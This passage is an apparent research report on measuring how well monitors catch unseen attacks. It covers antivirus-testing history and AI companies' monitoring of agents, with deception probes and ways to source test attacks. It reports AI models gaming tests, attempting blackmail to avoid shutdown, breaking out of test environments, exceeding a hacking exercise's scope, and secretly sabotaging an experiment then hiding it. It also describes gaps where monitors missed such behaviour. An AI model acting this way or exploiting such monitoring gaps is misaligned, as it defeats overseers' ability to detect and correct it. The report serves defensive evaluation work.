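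The tester should also keep watching after the first detection. Botacin and colleagues found that for more than half of the samples, at least one scanner that had detected the sample stopped detecting it at some point during the month. Detection later returned for most of these samples, but a customer attacked in the meantime would not have benefited from the earlier detection.

O'Donnell proposed measuring the chance that a given computer escapes infection, which combines recognition and update speed. He imagined a new virus that infects 5% of all computers before the only vendor releases an update. The scanner's accuracy on that virus was 0%, yet 95% of computers escaped. A faster vendor might have limited infections to 1%, letting 99% escape, with a scanner no better at recognising the virus in advance. However, the result also depends on how fast the virus spreads, so it doesn't measure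 the product alone.

### What AI companies publish about their monitoring

AI companies rely heavily on offline monitoring for the agents their own staff use, which means the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. Further filters discard some of the monitor's flags, and people review the rest and decide whether to escalate them for fuller investigation or response. A score for the monitor alone covers only part of this pipeline.

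The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed the public evidence in its 2026 paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. It found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything on the subject, and that outsiders couldn't judge from it how well either company's monitoring pipeline works. Both companies use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain the harmful actions a misbehaving agent might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but a later filter can still discard a flag before anyone sees it.

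OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This result is impressive only if employees noticed most of the misbehaviour. If there were 100 attacks and employees noticed only the ten most obvious, a monitor that caught those ten and missed the other 90 would get the same perfect result.

GovAI's criticism of Anthropic has a small exception. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of the filters behind one of its monitors. Staff put five attack transcripts into a day's traffic, and the filters kept four. Five transcripts are too few to give a reliable rate, and Anthropic says it regularly changes the filters without checking how many attacks they then lose. It also says it did not run adversarially generated transcripts through the whole pipeline. The monitor had flagged two incidents in which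 the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the full pipeline did not surface them.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

1. the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
3. the share of those that the reviewer escalates
4. the delay between an attack and its detection.

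Its fifth recommendation is to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

### How a 90% monitor can lead to 48%

With invented figures, here is what happens to 10,000 attacks in such a pipeline:

| Step | Share that passes | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the session | 95% | 9,500 |
| The monitor flags the attack | 90% | 8,550 |
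| The flag reaches a person | 70% | 5,985 |
| The person escalates it | 80% | 4,788 |

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.48

The company could truthfully advertise a monitor that catches 90% of attacks, even though its staff act on fewer than half. Getting more flags to a person would help more than improving the monitor. If 90% of flags reached a person instead of 70%, staff would act on about 62% of attacks. Raising the monitor's detection rate from 90% to 99% would bring that figure to only about 53%.

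The multiplication only works if each rate describes the attacks that survived the previous step. The third rate is easy to get wrong because most flags in ordinary traffic may be false alarms. In Anthropic's test, the filters removed 95% of all flags but let through four of the five planted attacks. The third rate should therefore be the 80% of attacks that survived. Using the 5% of flags that survived would make the system look far worse than it is.

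The first rate has a similar problem, since a company can monitor 95% of sessions without monitoring 95% of attacks. If half of the attacks happened in the unmonitored 5%, the total would fall from 48% to about 25%. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. Yet in July 2026 its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that the monitors that read the models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. A company may also not know about a gap. When the evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's monitoring from the inside, it found that the system missed calls by subagents, helpers that an agent starts to do part of its work.

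A company can avoid some of these mistakes by testing the whole chain of monitors and human reviewers at once. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way into the system, across all agent activity and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The US airport security agency tests its screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays. Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, so the measured detection rate is probably higher than the real one.

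This is the AI version of a whole-product test, and it has the same weakness, which is that one overall figure doesn't show at which step attacks were missed. The company should therefore log each planted attack at every step. If it also wants to know how the monitor does without updates, it should run a frozen copy on the same transcripts.

### The delay before anyone acts

An attack may do harm before the company catches it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three parts: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began the review three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. A faster monitor could have shortened the delay by at most 15 minutes.

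Delays can be far longer when no monitor covers the activity or none raises a flag. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, Anthropic's own account shows that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic found it only after it began to review transcripts of its tests, two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. A company that measures delay only from its monitor's flags will leave out such cases, just as Botacin and colleagues left out the malware that no scanner had detected by day 30.

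The number of reviewers also limits the speed. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50, after filters have picked out the most worrying. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from one incident would take 100 weeks. Reviewers could presumably speed up in an emergency, but nobody knows by how much, so a tester should measure the delay both on a quiet day and when many flags arrive at once.

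### How quickly a monitor can learn a new attack

These delays concern a single attack. The attack opportunity window of Botacin and colleagues instead measures how long a new attack method keeps working before the defender updates the detector. A company may stop one agent within minutes but still need weeks before its monitor reliably catches others doing the same thing.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, gives a rough idea of the time involved. After the incidents in its tests, the company paused the riskier environments in which its unreleased models train by trial and error. The pause lasted several weeks, during which the company built and deployed a classifier for those environments. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them or an updated classifier was ready. This isn't a measured response time, because the company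 was building new monitoring rather than updating existing monitoring, and it didn't say when the new classifier first caught the behaviour that prompted the work.

To measure directly how quickly a monitor can be updated, a tester could give the developer one new attack and hold back several others from the same family. The response time would run from the handover until an updated monitor catches most of the held-back attacks. If the tester held none back, a developer could appear to respond within minutes by blocking the exact wording of the first attack.

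The tester should also rerun the old attacks and the benign cases after each update, because an update can make a monitor worse in some respects. When Anthropic changed one of its monitors so that it reasoned in writing before judging, the monitor's detection of synthetic attacks rose from 92% to 100%. But it flagged only five of seven transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour from the company's own use, while the old version had flagged six, though a difference of one transcript may be chance. The share of internal traffic that the monitor flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%, although the two figures come from different periods. If the new monitor caused that rise, the filters and reviewers behind it had to handle about three times as many flags.

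## How different an unseen attack is from the known ones

An unseen attack may be a reworded version of an old one, or it may be unlike anything tried before. A monitor that catches nearly all reworded attacks may still miss most attacks of the second kind. A detection rate on "new attacks" therefore means little unless the tester says how much those attacks differ from known ones.

### Four degrees of novelty

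Suppose the builders of a virus scanner know of one kind of ransomware, which arrives as an email attachment and encrypts the victim's files. The builders of an AI monitor know of one kind of cheating, in which a coding agent makes its program exit before the tests can fail. Later attacks can differ from these to four degrees:

| Degree of novelty | Malware example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| New variant of a known attack | The same ransomware, repacked so that its bytes change | The same early exit, in differently written code |
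| New family, known method | Another gang's ransomware, written from scratch, which also arrives by email and encrypts files | The agent marks the tests as ones to skip, so again they never run |
| New method | Ransomware that spreads by itself through a flaw in Windows, as WannaCry did | The agent works out the answer beforehand and stores it, so that a slow program looks fast |
| New aim | A program that secretly mines cryptocurrency and leaves the files alone | The agent tries to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down |

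The AI examples are realistic. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models exited early, skipped tests and stored answers. They also cite a staged scenario in which models attempted blackmail.

How different an attack is depends on which attacks the monitor's builders already had. If a company's training data contain many examples of blackmail but none of cheating on tests, the early exit is the attack with a new aim. A tester can sort attacks by asking, in order, whether any known attack has the same aim, whether any of those also uses the same method, and whether any of those also belongs to the same family. The first "no" gives the degree of difference. If all three answers are "yes", the attack is a variant.

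People can disagree about the answers to these questions. For example, one could call skipping the tests a new method. It's best if two people sort the attacks independently before anyone runs the monitor, because after seeing the results it is tempting to describe every missed attack as a new method.

A less familiar attack isn't always harder to catch. A general-purpose model told to look for suspicious conduct will probably recognise a blackmail letter, even if its instructions don't mention blackmail. But it may miss a variant of a familiar attack in the middle of a very long transcript.

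### Five ways to hold attacks out

A frozen test holds out everything that appears after a set date. Researchers who can't wait for new attacks withhold part of an existing collection from the monitor instead. Which part they withhold determines how novel the tested attacks are.

| Held out | What is new to the monitor | Degree of novelty it mostly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cases picked at random | The individual case | New variants |
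| Cases after a date | Whatever attackers have come up with since | A mixture, probably with many variants and few new aims |
| A whole source, such as one public dataset | The source's wording, format and topics | New families, usually with known methods |
| A whole kind of attack | The method or the aim | New methods or new aims, depending on how the researchers define a kind |
| A monitored model | The system that the monitor watches | None of the four, since every attack can be familiar |

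Picking the test attacks at random is the usual choice and the easiest on the monitor. Researchers often do this by cross-validation. They shuffle the collection, divide it into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. If the collection contains 50 variants of one attack, about 40 are in the training data each time, and the monitor only has to recognise the other ten or so.

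### Time order and class balance

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this flatters malware classifiers. They took 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and retested two well-known classifiers called Drebin and MaMaDroid. They set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. The benign and malicious apps in each part of the test come from the same period.
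3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use.

Their main measure was the F1 score. It combines the detection rate with precision, which is the share of flagged apps that really are malicious:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

With 10% malware in both training and testing, these were the scores:

| How the researchers split the apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
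|---|---|---|
| At random, by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Testing on apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules kept | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Cross-validation more than doubled MaMaDroid's apparent performance. Old malware is easier to detect than future malware because later collections tend to include relatives of earlier families. When the benign apps are newer than the malicious ones, a classifier can also learn to tell new apps from old ones, for instance by treating an app as benign because it uses an Android function that didn't exist when the malware was written.

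Breaking the third rule can hide the problem altogether. MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from a collection in which 86% of the apps were malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even with the time order right. But a program that flags every app would score almost as much on that test:

2 × 0.9 × 1 ÷ (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95

The rules also changed which classifier looked best. Of the three that the researchers compared, MaMaDroid had the best published score and the worst realistic one. To compare them over time, they computed F1 for each month of 2015 and 2016 and took the area under the resulting curve. For *N* months with scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ:

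AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] ÷ (*N* − 1)

AUT stands for "area under time". A deep-learning classifier scored 0.64, ahead of Drebin's 0.58, although Drebin did better in the first few months. Because AUT is an average, a classifier that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 gets the same 0.6 as one that stays at 0.6 throughout, so the monthly scores are worth publishing too.

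Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the study in *TESSERACT*, training on apps from 2014 and testing on the next four years. Drebin's F1 fell from 0.85 under cross-validation to 0.47, and the deep-learning classifier's from 0.84 to 0.36. Drebin scored higher over this longer period, so two years of testing had not settled which classifier ages better. The newer study also used a smaller set of app features, which may have affected the ranking. Breaking the second rule lowered Drebin's score this time, to 0.30, so mismatched periods can evidently distort a score in either direction.

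Neither study separates the degrees of novelty, and the later apps include both variants and new families. Benign apps also change over the years, which can add false alarms. The rules are the main part of this work that AI testers can use. If all the attack transcripts come from this year's agent and all the benign ones from last year's, a monitor may learn to tell the two agents apart and only appear to detect attacks.

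### Holding out a whole dataset

Datasets can differ in the same unhelpful way. One may consist entirely of emails and another of single-sentence requests. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested how much probes depend on such differences by leaving out one dataset at a time.

Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some asked directly for harmful help, some tried to talk a model out of its rules, and others contained instructions planted in emails or tool results. The benign prompts included ordinary questions and emails. After merging the smallest dataset into a very similar one, Fomin trained a probe on 16 of the remaining 17, tested it on the last, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC over all the held-out prompts was well below the figure from five-part cross-validation:

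| Model whose activations the probe reads | Cross-validation | One dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that probes score 8.0 to 16.5 points lower on datasets left out of training than in cross-validation, though the scores for the smallest model imply a gap of nearly 17. In cross-validation, all four probes score almost perfectly and about equally well. On the left-out datasets, the probes on the two Qwen models do considerably worse than the other two.

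The likely shortcut is to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, since six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. For example, a probe that recognises emails from the archive of the energy company Enron can call them benign without checking for an attack. To test whether this was possible, Fomin trained another classifier to identify each prompt's dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same Llama activations as the main probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler components.

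This proves only that the shortcut was available, and Fomin doesn't claim that it caused the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of email attacks and fell by 34 on a dataset of attacks through tools, for a small overall loss. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

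Some of the gap may also come from the way Fomin calculated it. The held-out scores come from 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Pooling these scores can lower the AUROC even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. This affects cross-validation less because its five probes learn from nearly the same data. This part of the gap still matters in practice, because a company with one fixed threshold would have trouble with scores that shift between sources of traffic.

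Accuracy varied widely between datasets, which the overall figures don't show. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training, the Llama probe's accuracy on it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7% in one case, but from 94.5% to 69.1% in another. Results also depended on the monitored model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions planted in tool results, but with Qwen 3.5 2B it caught none.

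Leaving out a dataset is only a fair test if the other datasets don't contain the same prompts. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. The duplicates were all benign, so they couldn't have helped the probe recognise attacks, but they may have made its false alarm rate look too low.

### Holding out a kind of misbehaviour

A dataset the monitor has never seen may still contain a familiar kind of attack. Two of Fomin's datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of direct requests for harmful help. When Fomin left one at a time out of training, the probe could learn from the other and caught 71.1% of their attacks overall. When Fomin left out both, it caught 44.6%.

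Detection of the other kinds of attack in this experiment barely fell. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, it went from 70.8% to 69.8%. That small drop is less reassuring than it looks, because several datasets of mixed attacks also contained jailbreaks and apparently stayed in the training data. To hold out a kind of attack, a tester has to check every data source for it, even those whose names don't mention it.

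Yang and colleagues held out specification gaming. They used 153,581 examples of other misbehaviour and benign work to train monitors from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained a separate monitor on each type of misbehaviour and another on the full set. The full set apparently contained no specification gaming, since they describe that category as unseen.

The version trained only on safety violations in code missed 86% of the gaming in code. Even the version trained on the full set missed 70%, while the untrained model missed only 49%. A version trained on examples of sycophancy and bias, in which a model gives a wrong answer because someone has suggested it, missed little misbehaviour of any kind, but it flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign cases, depending on the category.

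Yang and colleagues conclude that training generalises poorly to new kinds of misbehaviour. When they repeated the experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B, they published the false alarm rates in full, and these complicate the conclusion. The results for gaming in code were:

| Training data | Gaming flagged | Benign cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 47% |
| Safety violations in code | 10% | 1% |
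| Sycophancy and bias in question answering | 85% | 79% |
| Full set | 22% | 0.7% |

The untrained model was barely better than guessing, since it flagged nearly half of the honest solutions too. After training on the full set, it missed 78% of the gaming, which is far more than before and a poor result. But its alarms were much more informative, because it flagged gaming about 30 times as often as benign work. Training may have made the monitor more reluctant to flag anything without making it worse at telling gaming from honest work. To find out, Yang and colleagues would have to compare the versions at the same false alarm rate, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't allow.

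### From one kind of lie to another

Researchers have studied transfer between kinds of deception in more detail, mostly with probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, started from a common way of training probes. They used a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, to tell the model Gemma 2 9B to act as an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases, they supplied the same factual statement as the model's answer. They left out the last few tokens so that the probe would respond to the instruction to deceive rather than to whether the statement was true.

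They wrote many versions of these prompts, for white lies, concealment, lying under pressure and so on, and tested the resulting probes on ten deception datasets. The standard prompts gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, which they chose using a small separate sample, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

The last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing how it did on that dataset. With many probes to choose from, one will often do well partly by luck. They therefore made artificial datasets for 16 types of deception and checked whether the probe meant for each type did best. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 types and beat the standard probe for 12. Knowing the type of lie in advance seems to help, but a company facing a new type won't have that knowledge.

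Natarajan and colleagues also trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the general probes scored low because they had learned to detect something else, not because the lies left no trace in the activations. The near-perfect figures may be too high, though, since a probe trained and tested on one dataset can use that dataset's peculiarities, as Fomin's could.

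A probe can also do worse than chance on an unfamiliar kind of lie. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, built on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of different kinds of lies by open models. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from another dataset, which contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. For the simplest type of probe on Mistral Small 3.1 24B, reading the model at an early and a later layer, the AUROCs were:

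| Kind of lie | Early layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| The model denies knowing the user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The model gives a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| The model denies having dangerous knowledge that it has | 0.14 | 0.13 |

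An AUROC of 0.13 means that in 87% of pairs, the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. Reversing the scores would give 0.87, but only someone with labelled examples of this kind of lie would know to do that. Reversal would also turn the 0.84 in the first row into 0.16. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe may also have picked up some other feature that went with lies in the training examples but goes with honest answers here. On a second model, Gemma 2 27B, the AUROC was 0.35, so the reversal was much weaker.

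More variety in the training data didn't help, as the mixture of all three types of lie was not the best choice for any of the four test sets. In *Telling FIBS*, probes trained on a varied set did transfer well, so variety alone doesn't seem to be enough. Moustafa and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences between their probes may be chance. The reversal is harder to dismiss as chance, because it appeared across several probe designs and the original Liars' Bench study had reported an AUROC of 0.12 on the same kind of lie with another model.

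### Known attacks on a new model

When a company replaces its agent, its probe may stop working even if the attacks stay the same. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to build a monitor that would still work after such a change. The monitor reads the monitored model's attention, the mechanism that lets the model draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight.

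Attention weights contain signs of trouble, but in different heads in different models. On one made-up detail in a response, an attention-based signal was near its maximum at head 13 of layer 30 in Llama 2 7B but almost absent at the same position in Mistral 7B. The correlation between the two models across all 1,024 head positions was 0.04. Bar-Shalom and colleagues therefore designed LEMON so that renumbering the heads within a layer doesn't change its output. It treats the tokens as points in a network, with the attention weights on the links between them, and looks for patterns in that network.

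They trained LEMON on five language models and tested it on a sixth, leaving out each of the six in turn:

| Monitor | Hallucinations (AUROC) | Jailbreaks (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON, better of two versions | 0.694 | 0.650 |
| Best existing method | 0.598 | 0.585 |
| Probe on activations | 0.514 | 0.472 |

Hallucinations are claims that a model makes up. For jailbreaks, the monitor had to predict from the prompt whether the attack would succeed. One version of LEMON did better on hallucinations and another on jailbreaks, but both beat the other methods on average. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tried a version that depended on how the heads were numbered, which scored only 0.587 on hallucinations. This supports their explanation of why monitors fail to carry over. The ordinary probe was unlikely to do well, because its weights only suit the models it was trained on.

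This type of hold-out reveals little about new attacks. In the jailbreak test, Bar-Shalom and colleagues added the same string of characters to every harmful request, for every model, so only the model was new. LEMON also hasn't been tested on deception. With an AUROC below 0.7, it would be a weak monitor on its own, though a company might use it until staff have labelled enough transcripts from the new model to train a proper probe.

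### One score for each degree

A tester should report a separate detection rate for each degree of novelty, with the same threshold throughout. It also helps to train a copy of the monitor on similar attacks and run it on the same test. The copy gives an idea of how hard the attacks are for a monitor that has seen their like. With invented figures:

| Degree of novelty | Attacks | Caught by the frozen monitor | Caught by the retrained copy |
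|---|---|---|---|
| New variant | 400 | 95% | 97% |
| New family, known method | 200 | 80% | 96% |
| New method | 60 | 45% | 90% |
| New aim | 40 | 30% | 40% |

The overall detection rate is as high as 83% mainly because more than half of the attacks are variants. The separate rates for each kind of attack are more useful to a developer. The monitor misses more than half of the attacks with new methods, but the copy catches 90% of them, so better training data would probably help. Even the copy misses most of the attacks with new aims, so the developer may need a different kind of monitor for those.

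In 2019, Daniel Kang, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a similar comparison for image classifiers in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. They took classifiers trained to withstand one kind of deliberate distortion and tested them on others, such as simulated fog and snow. They divided each classifier's accuracy by that of classifiers trained against the distortion being tested, so that a severe distortion wouldn't by itself lower the score. In the invented example, the same calculation gives 45 ÷ 90 = 50% for new methods and 30 ÷ 40 = 75% for new aims. The monitor falls further short of its potential on new methods, although it catches fewer of the attacks with new aims.

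For the comparison, the tester needs extra attacks to train the copy and has to set both versions to the same false alarm rate. The copy may learn to recognise the source of the attacks, which would make them look easier to detect than they are. If the tester can't train a copy, the separate detection rates are still worth reporting, along with the number of attack families each rate is based on. Attacks on a newly installed model should have their own row in the table, even if the attacks are old. If the tester found no attacks with a new aim, the row for those attacks should show "0 attacks", so that nobody assumes the monitor passed.

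## Where the test attacks come from

A tester with zero attacks in the table's row for new aims can search the records for a real one, tempt an AI system into misbehaving, or produce an attack themselves.

A found case is a record of misbehaviour that nobody set out to cause. A provoked case comes from a staged setting where the tester gives the system a motive or an opportunity but doesn't tell it to misbehave. A made case is one the tester orders or builds, for instance by instructing a model to lie, editing a transcript or altering malware.

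| Source | What it shows if the monitor catches the case | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The monitor recognises something that really happened | Cases are few, often closely related, and limited to what somebody noticed |
| Provoked | The monitor recognises what a system does without being told to | The system may act differently because the setting looks fake |
| Made | The monitor recognises the behaviour the tester had in mind | The attack may not work, or may contain traces of how the tester made it |

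### The Consumer Reports viruses

Antivirus researchers argued bitterly in August 2006 about viruses created for testing. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests consumer products, had wanted to see how 12 antivirus products would cope with unfamiliar viruses for a comparison of them. It created 5,500 variants from six categories of known viruses, with help from the consultancy Independent Security Evaluators (Dunn, 2006, *Virus-creating magazine slammed*).

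Nearly the whole industry objected. Hawes, quoted in Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006), saw no need for the new viruses, because criminals were already writing plenty. David Emm of Kaspersky told Dunn that his company was adding about 200 signatures a day. If each signature stood for one new virus, a tester could have collected 5,500 real ones in four weeks.

Igor Muttik of McAfee, who helped pioneer the frozen test, warned that viruses made for a test can leak and cause real trouble. Eckelberry's *McAfee sheds doubt on Consumer Reports review* reports that Muttik also rejected the claim that these were the viruses people were most likely to encounter, which the testers could not know.

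Harley (2006) raised a more technical doubt in *AV Testing SANS virus creation*. Consumer Reports had published so little about its method that outsiders couldn't tell whether the variants worked. Harley suspected that the testers had used virus generators, which are notorious for producing viruses that can't replicate.

Broken files would bias the test in favour of cruder scanners. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,500 variants didn't work. A scanner that caught every working virus and correctly ignored the broken files would score 4,500 ÷ 5,500 = 82%. A cruder scanner that flagged anything containing a scrap of virus code would score 100%, so it would rank first despite raising more false alarms.

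The defenders argued that the direct way to test whether a scanner detects new viruses is to try it on new viruses. Evon Beckford of Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, told the technology news site Datamation that real virus writers mostly modify existing viruses too. Alan Paller, research director of the security training organisation SANS, asked in its newsletter (2006) why anyone would buy antivirus products that are bad at finding new viruses. He thought the vendors should thank Consumer Reports for doing research for them.

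Seltzer (2006), in *Ethics and Virus Testing*, thought the fear that test viruses would leak was exaggerated, since he knew of no notorious case of one escaping. He also saw a weakness in the frozen test, because a longer freeze gives the tester more new viruses but means the result describes an older product.

In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Drsolly (2006) called making new viruses one of the worst ways to test a scanner, about as good as throwing dice. He reasoned that one person can design a virus to get past a particular product's heuristics, while another may happen to write one that an existing signature already covers. The scanner's score therefore depends heavily on the choices of whoever made the test viruses.

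Harley's and Drsolly's objections bear on whether the results are right, while the danger of a leak is only a reason not to run such a test. Consumer Reports could have answered Harley by publishing evidence that each file worked. Drsolly would have been harder to answer, because no amount of checking can show that a tester's inventions resemble an attacker's. Beckford's point about modified viruses helps only with new variants. A collection derived from six categories of known virus can show how well a scanner handles those, but reveals little about how it handles new methods or aims.

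Later that month critics attacked Consumer Reports again, this time for testing anti-spyware products without any real malware. Virus Bulletin's *More ConsumerReports complaints* (2006) explains that the magazine had used Spycar, a program that imitates what spyware does. Spycar is meant for testing products that watch behaviour, but Consumer Reports used it to test scans of stored files. In eWeek's *The Malware Testing Standards Problem*, Seltzer wrote that both of the magazine's tests would have been more useful if they had also included real malware. That seems the best lesson from the dispute, since a tester who runs both real attacks and attacks written for testing can check whether they give similar results.

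### The ban on creating malware and its exception

AMTSO took the industry's side when it adopted its testing principles in October 2008. The amended version, *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018), begins with the rule that testing must not endanger the public, and under that rule it forbids testers to create new malware. But it says that testers can have legitimate reasons to modify existing malware, and that the ban isn't meant to stop them.

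AMTSO doesn't define how much a tester may change a program before it counts as new. It mentions packers, which wrap a program so that its bytes look different, as one reason the distinction has become less clear. Consumer Reports could have tried to use the exception, since it described its viruses as variants of known ones.

Altered samples now make up a large part of SE Labs' ransomware tests. It was unclear whether the lab had altered the files in its 2018 test of Cylance, but its recent reports disclose the practice. SE Labs' *Largest Public Test Tackles 556 Ransomware Scenarios* describes sending known ransomware to a protected computer, along with two variations of each sample designed to evade detection. According to CrowdStrike, a vendor whose product SE Labs tested with 649 ransomware files, about a third of the files were originals and the rest were new variants.

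SE Labs' *Enterprise Advanced Security Ransomware Security Testing Methodology* (2023) also requires the lab to try every test case on an unprotected machine to check that the attack works, which addresses Harley's main worry. The lab tests each original attack alongside two variations. If a product stops the original but misses both variations, the alteration is the likely reason.

The variations belong to known families, so they test the lowest degree of novelty, although SE Labs reasonably argues that a product which stops them is doing more than reacting to past attacks. SE Labs' *Advanced Security Test Report* (2025) gives CrowdStrike's product 100% for detection, protection and the handling of legitimate software, and SE Labs announced perfect scores for Symantec's product in the test with 556 files. When a product stops everything, its scores can't show whether the altered files were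 harder to detect than the originals, and the alterations may have been slight.

### Why AI testers can't simply adopt the ban

The strongest argument for the ban, that real malware is plentiful, doesn't apply to serious misbehaviour by AI systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

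Another small set comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. All nine involved the same model and exercise, so a monitor that catches one may well catch the rest.

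Milder misbehaviour is easier to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents for it. Such transcripts have the advantage that the agent was doing real work, so there was no test for it to notice. But a tester who used only cases from real transcripts would have very few examples of the behaviour that companies most want to catch.

AI testers can also make and share attacks in cases where making a computer virus would be reckless. A leaked virus can copy itself from one computer to the next, but a transcript is a text file and does nothing by itself.

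The most serious remaining risk arises while the tester is producing the transcript, because an agent with working tools can do real damage during a test. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is. A configuration mistake caused Anthropic's four incidents, which also happened during tests. AMTSO's broader rule, that testing must not endanger the public, applies to AI testers even if the ban on making attacks doesn't.

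A transcript can also contain a working method of attack, or real passwords and personal details, and publishing it can contaminate later tests.

Some researchers go further and train a model to misbehave. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat, then put it in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. It carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. This gives testers attacks that they couldn't get from the ordinary models. But the trained model is itself a risk, because somebody could copy it or deploy it by mistake.

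### When the model suspects a test

Provoked cases are useful because nobody has told the model what to do. Anthropic describes a staged AI laboratory in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment. The model secretly disabled part of the experiment, let the run appear to succeed and admitted the change only when asked directly. A tester instructing the model to commit sabotage might not have thought of this method.

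Staging can also produce many cases. After its four real incidents, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises whose only solution was outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, producing about 123 transcripts of such behaviour. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

In every harmful run, however, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 usually thought the whole environment was a simulation. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, it thought the computers were real but the people were bots or actors. Everything was in fact simulated, and Anthropic admits that it can't separate the effect of this suspicion from a real willingness to do harm.

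In nearly all of these attacks, the agent makes a remark about simulation. This is a problem for testing monitors because a monitor could learn to treat the remark as a sign of misbehaviour, then miss an agent that does the same harm without it. The high rates also don't predict how often agents will misbehave at work, because Anthropic's automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

### METR's mixture of natural and prompted cases

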